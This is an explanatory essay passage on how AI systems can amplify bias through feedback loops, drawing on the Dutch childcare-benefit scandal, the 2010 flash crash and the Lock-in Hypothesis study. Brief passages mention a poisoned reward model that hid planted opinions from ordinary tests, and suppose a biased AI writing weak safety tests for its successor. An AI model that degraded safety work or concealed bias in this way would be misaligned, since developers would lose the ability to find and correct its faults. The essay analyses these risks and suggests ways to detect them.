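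The agency also compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 selected in other ways, and found no sign that staff had treated the first group more harshly. For example, when parents failed to answer a request for childcare documents in full, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases selected by the model and 14 of 197 others. Two outside professors checked the study's design and results. But one of the two comparison groups proved unsuitable, and the study did not test whether the model had selected the right people. Amnesty International's main objection therefore stands: foreign parents were more likely to face a check, and a check could lead to ruin.

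### A fast loop without social bias

The Dutch affair unfolded over years, but an automated loop can also do damage in minutes. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) calls this the largest one-day drop on record.

An investment firm used a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Under such a rule, the program's own sales can cause it to sell faster. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If high-speed traders buy these and pass them back and forth among themselves, volume may double to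 20,000 even though nobody wants to keep the contracts, and the program then sells 1,800.

The program was not solely to blame. Chilton (2010), a member of the US commission that regulates futures trading, says in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous, and buyers were scarce. The disruption spread to other markets within minutes as traders moved between them. The futures exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which its price stopped falling.

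The crash shows that when a system reacts to a signal that its own actions affect, the resulting loop can move faster than people can judge what is happening. It was not a case of bias amplification, because the selling program did not learn anything or treat any group unfairly. The quick recovery also depended on investors having other information about what the shares were worth, and many biased systems lack a comparable check.

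### The argument for a larger disaster

A disaster affecting a whole society would probably need several conditions together. The argument that AI could bring them about has five steps:

1. Many institutions come to rely on the same few models.
2. The models' errors therefore fall on the same people.
3. The systems make decisions faster than people can review them.
4. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the bias.
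5. The models' output replaces independent data, so nobody can correct the bias later.

Shared errors can make a small bias much more serious. Suppose every bank wrongly refuses 5% of good borrowers. If the banks' errors are independent, a good borrower who applies to four banks has a 1 in 160,000 chance of being refused by all four. If all four banks use the same model and data, the chance is 1 in 20. The real overlap will usually lie between these extremes, as it did for the applicants whom pymetrics' models rejected at several employers.

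Competition between models helps only if their errors differ. Models trained on much the same text may share stereotypes, even if different companies made them. But separate copies of the same model can develop different biases if those biases come from chance events, as in the hiring game with invented villages. Competition also doesn't protect people who depend on a single public agency, as Dutch parents did for childcare benefit.

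Speed is a danger mainly in areas such as trading, where thousands of decisions can take effect before anyone notices a problem. Automatic pauses are a good defence there. In most areas where social bias matters, such as benefits and hiring, institutions have time for review, but the review may not be useful. Dutch officials reviewed every application that the model selected, but they didn't know why it had selected them, and the model remained in use for more than six years.

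Experiments support the concern about hidden bias. The poisoned reward model that favoured planted opinions agreed with people on ordinary answers as often as a clean one did. Audits can catch such a bias if the auditors compare the right groups or opinions, but they can't test every possible one. Trial use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model exposed failures that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and added new tests and monitoring before restoring limited use. This shows that a developer can still find and respond to such failures before a wide release.

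The loss of independent data is the most important step for lasting harm, because it determines whether a society can recover from the others. It is also the hardest to imagine happening completely, since residents still call the police, patients still fall ill, and researchers can still survey people without using a model. Some loops also correct themselves, as when patrols reduce the recorded crime that attracted them. A developer that keeps its human data can avoid the model collapse caused by training only on model output.

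Independent information helps only if someone acts on it. In 2017, the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the treatment of childcare benefit claimants as disproportionately harsh. Lawyers, journalists and parents had also warned of the problem, but for years the government failed to respond adequately, and the strict approach continued until 2019.

That affair also needed few of the five steps. One agency with a harsh policy harmed tens of thousands of people without fast decisions or a proven feedback loop. Harm on that scale is therefore much more likely than a disaster that depends on all five steps. A national or global disaster remains possible, but each step that people can prevent makes it less likely.

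### Could false beliefs become permanent?

A more ambitious version of the argument concerns beliefs instead of decisions about individuals. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users with added authority, and then learn from the strengthened beliefs. It predicts that a population could eventually settle on a false belief that new evidence can hardly change.

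Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each round has three steps:

1. Everyone makes a new measurement, which contains some random error.
2. The AI combines its own estimate with the users' estimates, giving each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁.
3. Each user combines their own measurements with the AI's estimate, giving its stated confidence a weight of λ₂.

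The mistake is that users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI learns from the result. False beliefs become permanent if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Each unit of the AI's confidence adds λ₂ units to each user's confidence, and each user returns λ₁ times that amount. With N − 1 users, (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units return to the AI. If that product is more than one, old confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so the random errors in the earliest measurements never average out. In simulations, the group approached the right answer when the product was 0.9, but every run settled on a wrong answer when it was 1.1.

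In the lock-in model, people keep collecting evidence but give it less and less weight compared with what they hear from the AI. So fresh human data, which limit the bias in Taori and Hashimoto's retraining loop, do not always prevent lock-in.

Qiu and colleagues call their condition relatively weak because, with 100 users, both weights need only exceed 0.1. Their reasoning depends on the AI adding up the users' confidence as if each had independent evidence. If the AI took an average instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than themselves, however many users there were. The researchers also note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger.

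They then simulated the loop in text, using copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. One hundred copies played people with different opinions on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert that summarised their views and reported back to them. On all four topics, opinions converged towards one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, opinions were initially spread around about 0.5 and ended near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

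This is weak evidence about people. The researchers told the simulated people to consult the expert, told them how much to trust it, and gave them no new evidence about the topic. The same model also played every part, so the group may have drifted towards the model's own opinion.

### Signs of lock-in in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for field evidence in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and looked especially at those about morality, politics and religion. They measured diversity mainly by how distantly related two randomly chosen concepts usually were. If new models reinforce what earlier users believed, diversity should start to fall faster when a new version arrives.

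| Test | Result on the main measure |
|---|---|
| Trend over time, GPT-4 users | Diversity fell |
| Trend over time, GPT-3.5 users | Diversity rose |
| Change in trend at three version updates | Downward each time |
| Effect of updates on the most active 1% of users | Downward, but could be due to chance (p = 0.07) |

The changes at the updates are the strongest part of this evidence, because most other influences on what people write would change gradually. But a new version may, for example, be better at some tasks or refuse different requests, which could change what people use it for even if it has learned nothing from earlier users. The results also varied with the measure of diversity, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred.

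Even a clear fall in diversity would not show that anyone had adopted a false belief, since people might be asking about fewer subjects. The researchers recommend experiments that randomly change what a chatbot tells its users. They also point to forces against lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion. These forces should be strongest where answers can be checked, as in mathematics, and weakest for moral and political beliefs.

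### AI systems that help to build their successors

Models now write training examples, grade other models' answers and carry out research for their developers. If a biased model does this work for its successor, it could pass the bias on, and people might not check enough of the work to notice. The developer would then have to correct a hidden bias with less independent data.

The outcome depends on whether each model strengthens or weakens the bias it inherits. A bias that grew by 20% each generation would be about six times as strong after ten generations, while one that shrank by 20% each time would fall to about a tenth of its original strength. Both patterns have occurred, in the retraining experiments of Roe and colleagues and in the growth of OpenAI's "goblin" habit, and the training method affects which one occurs.

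The harm could be greatest if the bias affected safety research, because developers need that research to find other faults. If a model wrote poor tests for its successor, the successor might keep its faults and write weak tests for the next model.

Neither the retraining experiments nor the goblin case tested for such a loop, so it remains a possibility. A developer could look for it by giving a model pairs of tasks that differ only in their stated purpose and comparing the quality of the work. The developer could also have people or unrelated models repeat a sample of the safety research.

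### What experts think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, asked about disasters in general. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%.

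The second outcome is a special case of the first, so its probability can't be higher. Different researchers answered the two versions, but the result suggests that the wording strongly affects such estimates. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. The survey also predates today's models.

Most importantly, neither question mentions bias or feedback loops. A researcher who answered 5% might have been thinking of engineered viruses, war or an AI system that seizes power. The survey therefore shows that many specialists take extreme outcomes seriously, but it can't be used to estimate how likely amplified bias is to cause one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also describes wide disagreement about the likelihood of losing control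 of AI, which is a reason to treat any single probability with caution.

Experts can say more about systems with a known record. The 2024 Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded that the benefits model led to unequal treatment and stigma, and criticised the lack of statistical correction for bias. In May 2026, a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*. These judgements rest on a documented case, but they concern discrimination in general rather than bias that grows through feedback.

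### What incident counts can show

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, up from 149 in 2023. The increase could mean that AI was causing more harm, that more people were using it, or that journalists were reporting more of its failures. Without knowing how many systems were in use, nobody can turn these counts into a rate of harm.

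A count can also give the Dutch affair, with tens of thousands of victims, the same weight as one offensive answer from a chatbot. Entries usually describe what went wrong at one time, so they don't show whether a bias was growing. To count cases of amplification, a database would need to record the bias in the original data, the bias in later versions of the system, and whether the system had learned from its own output.
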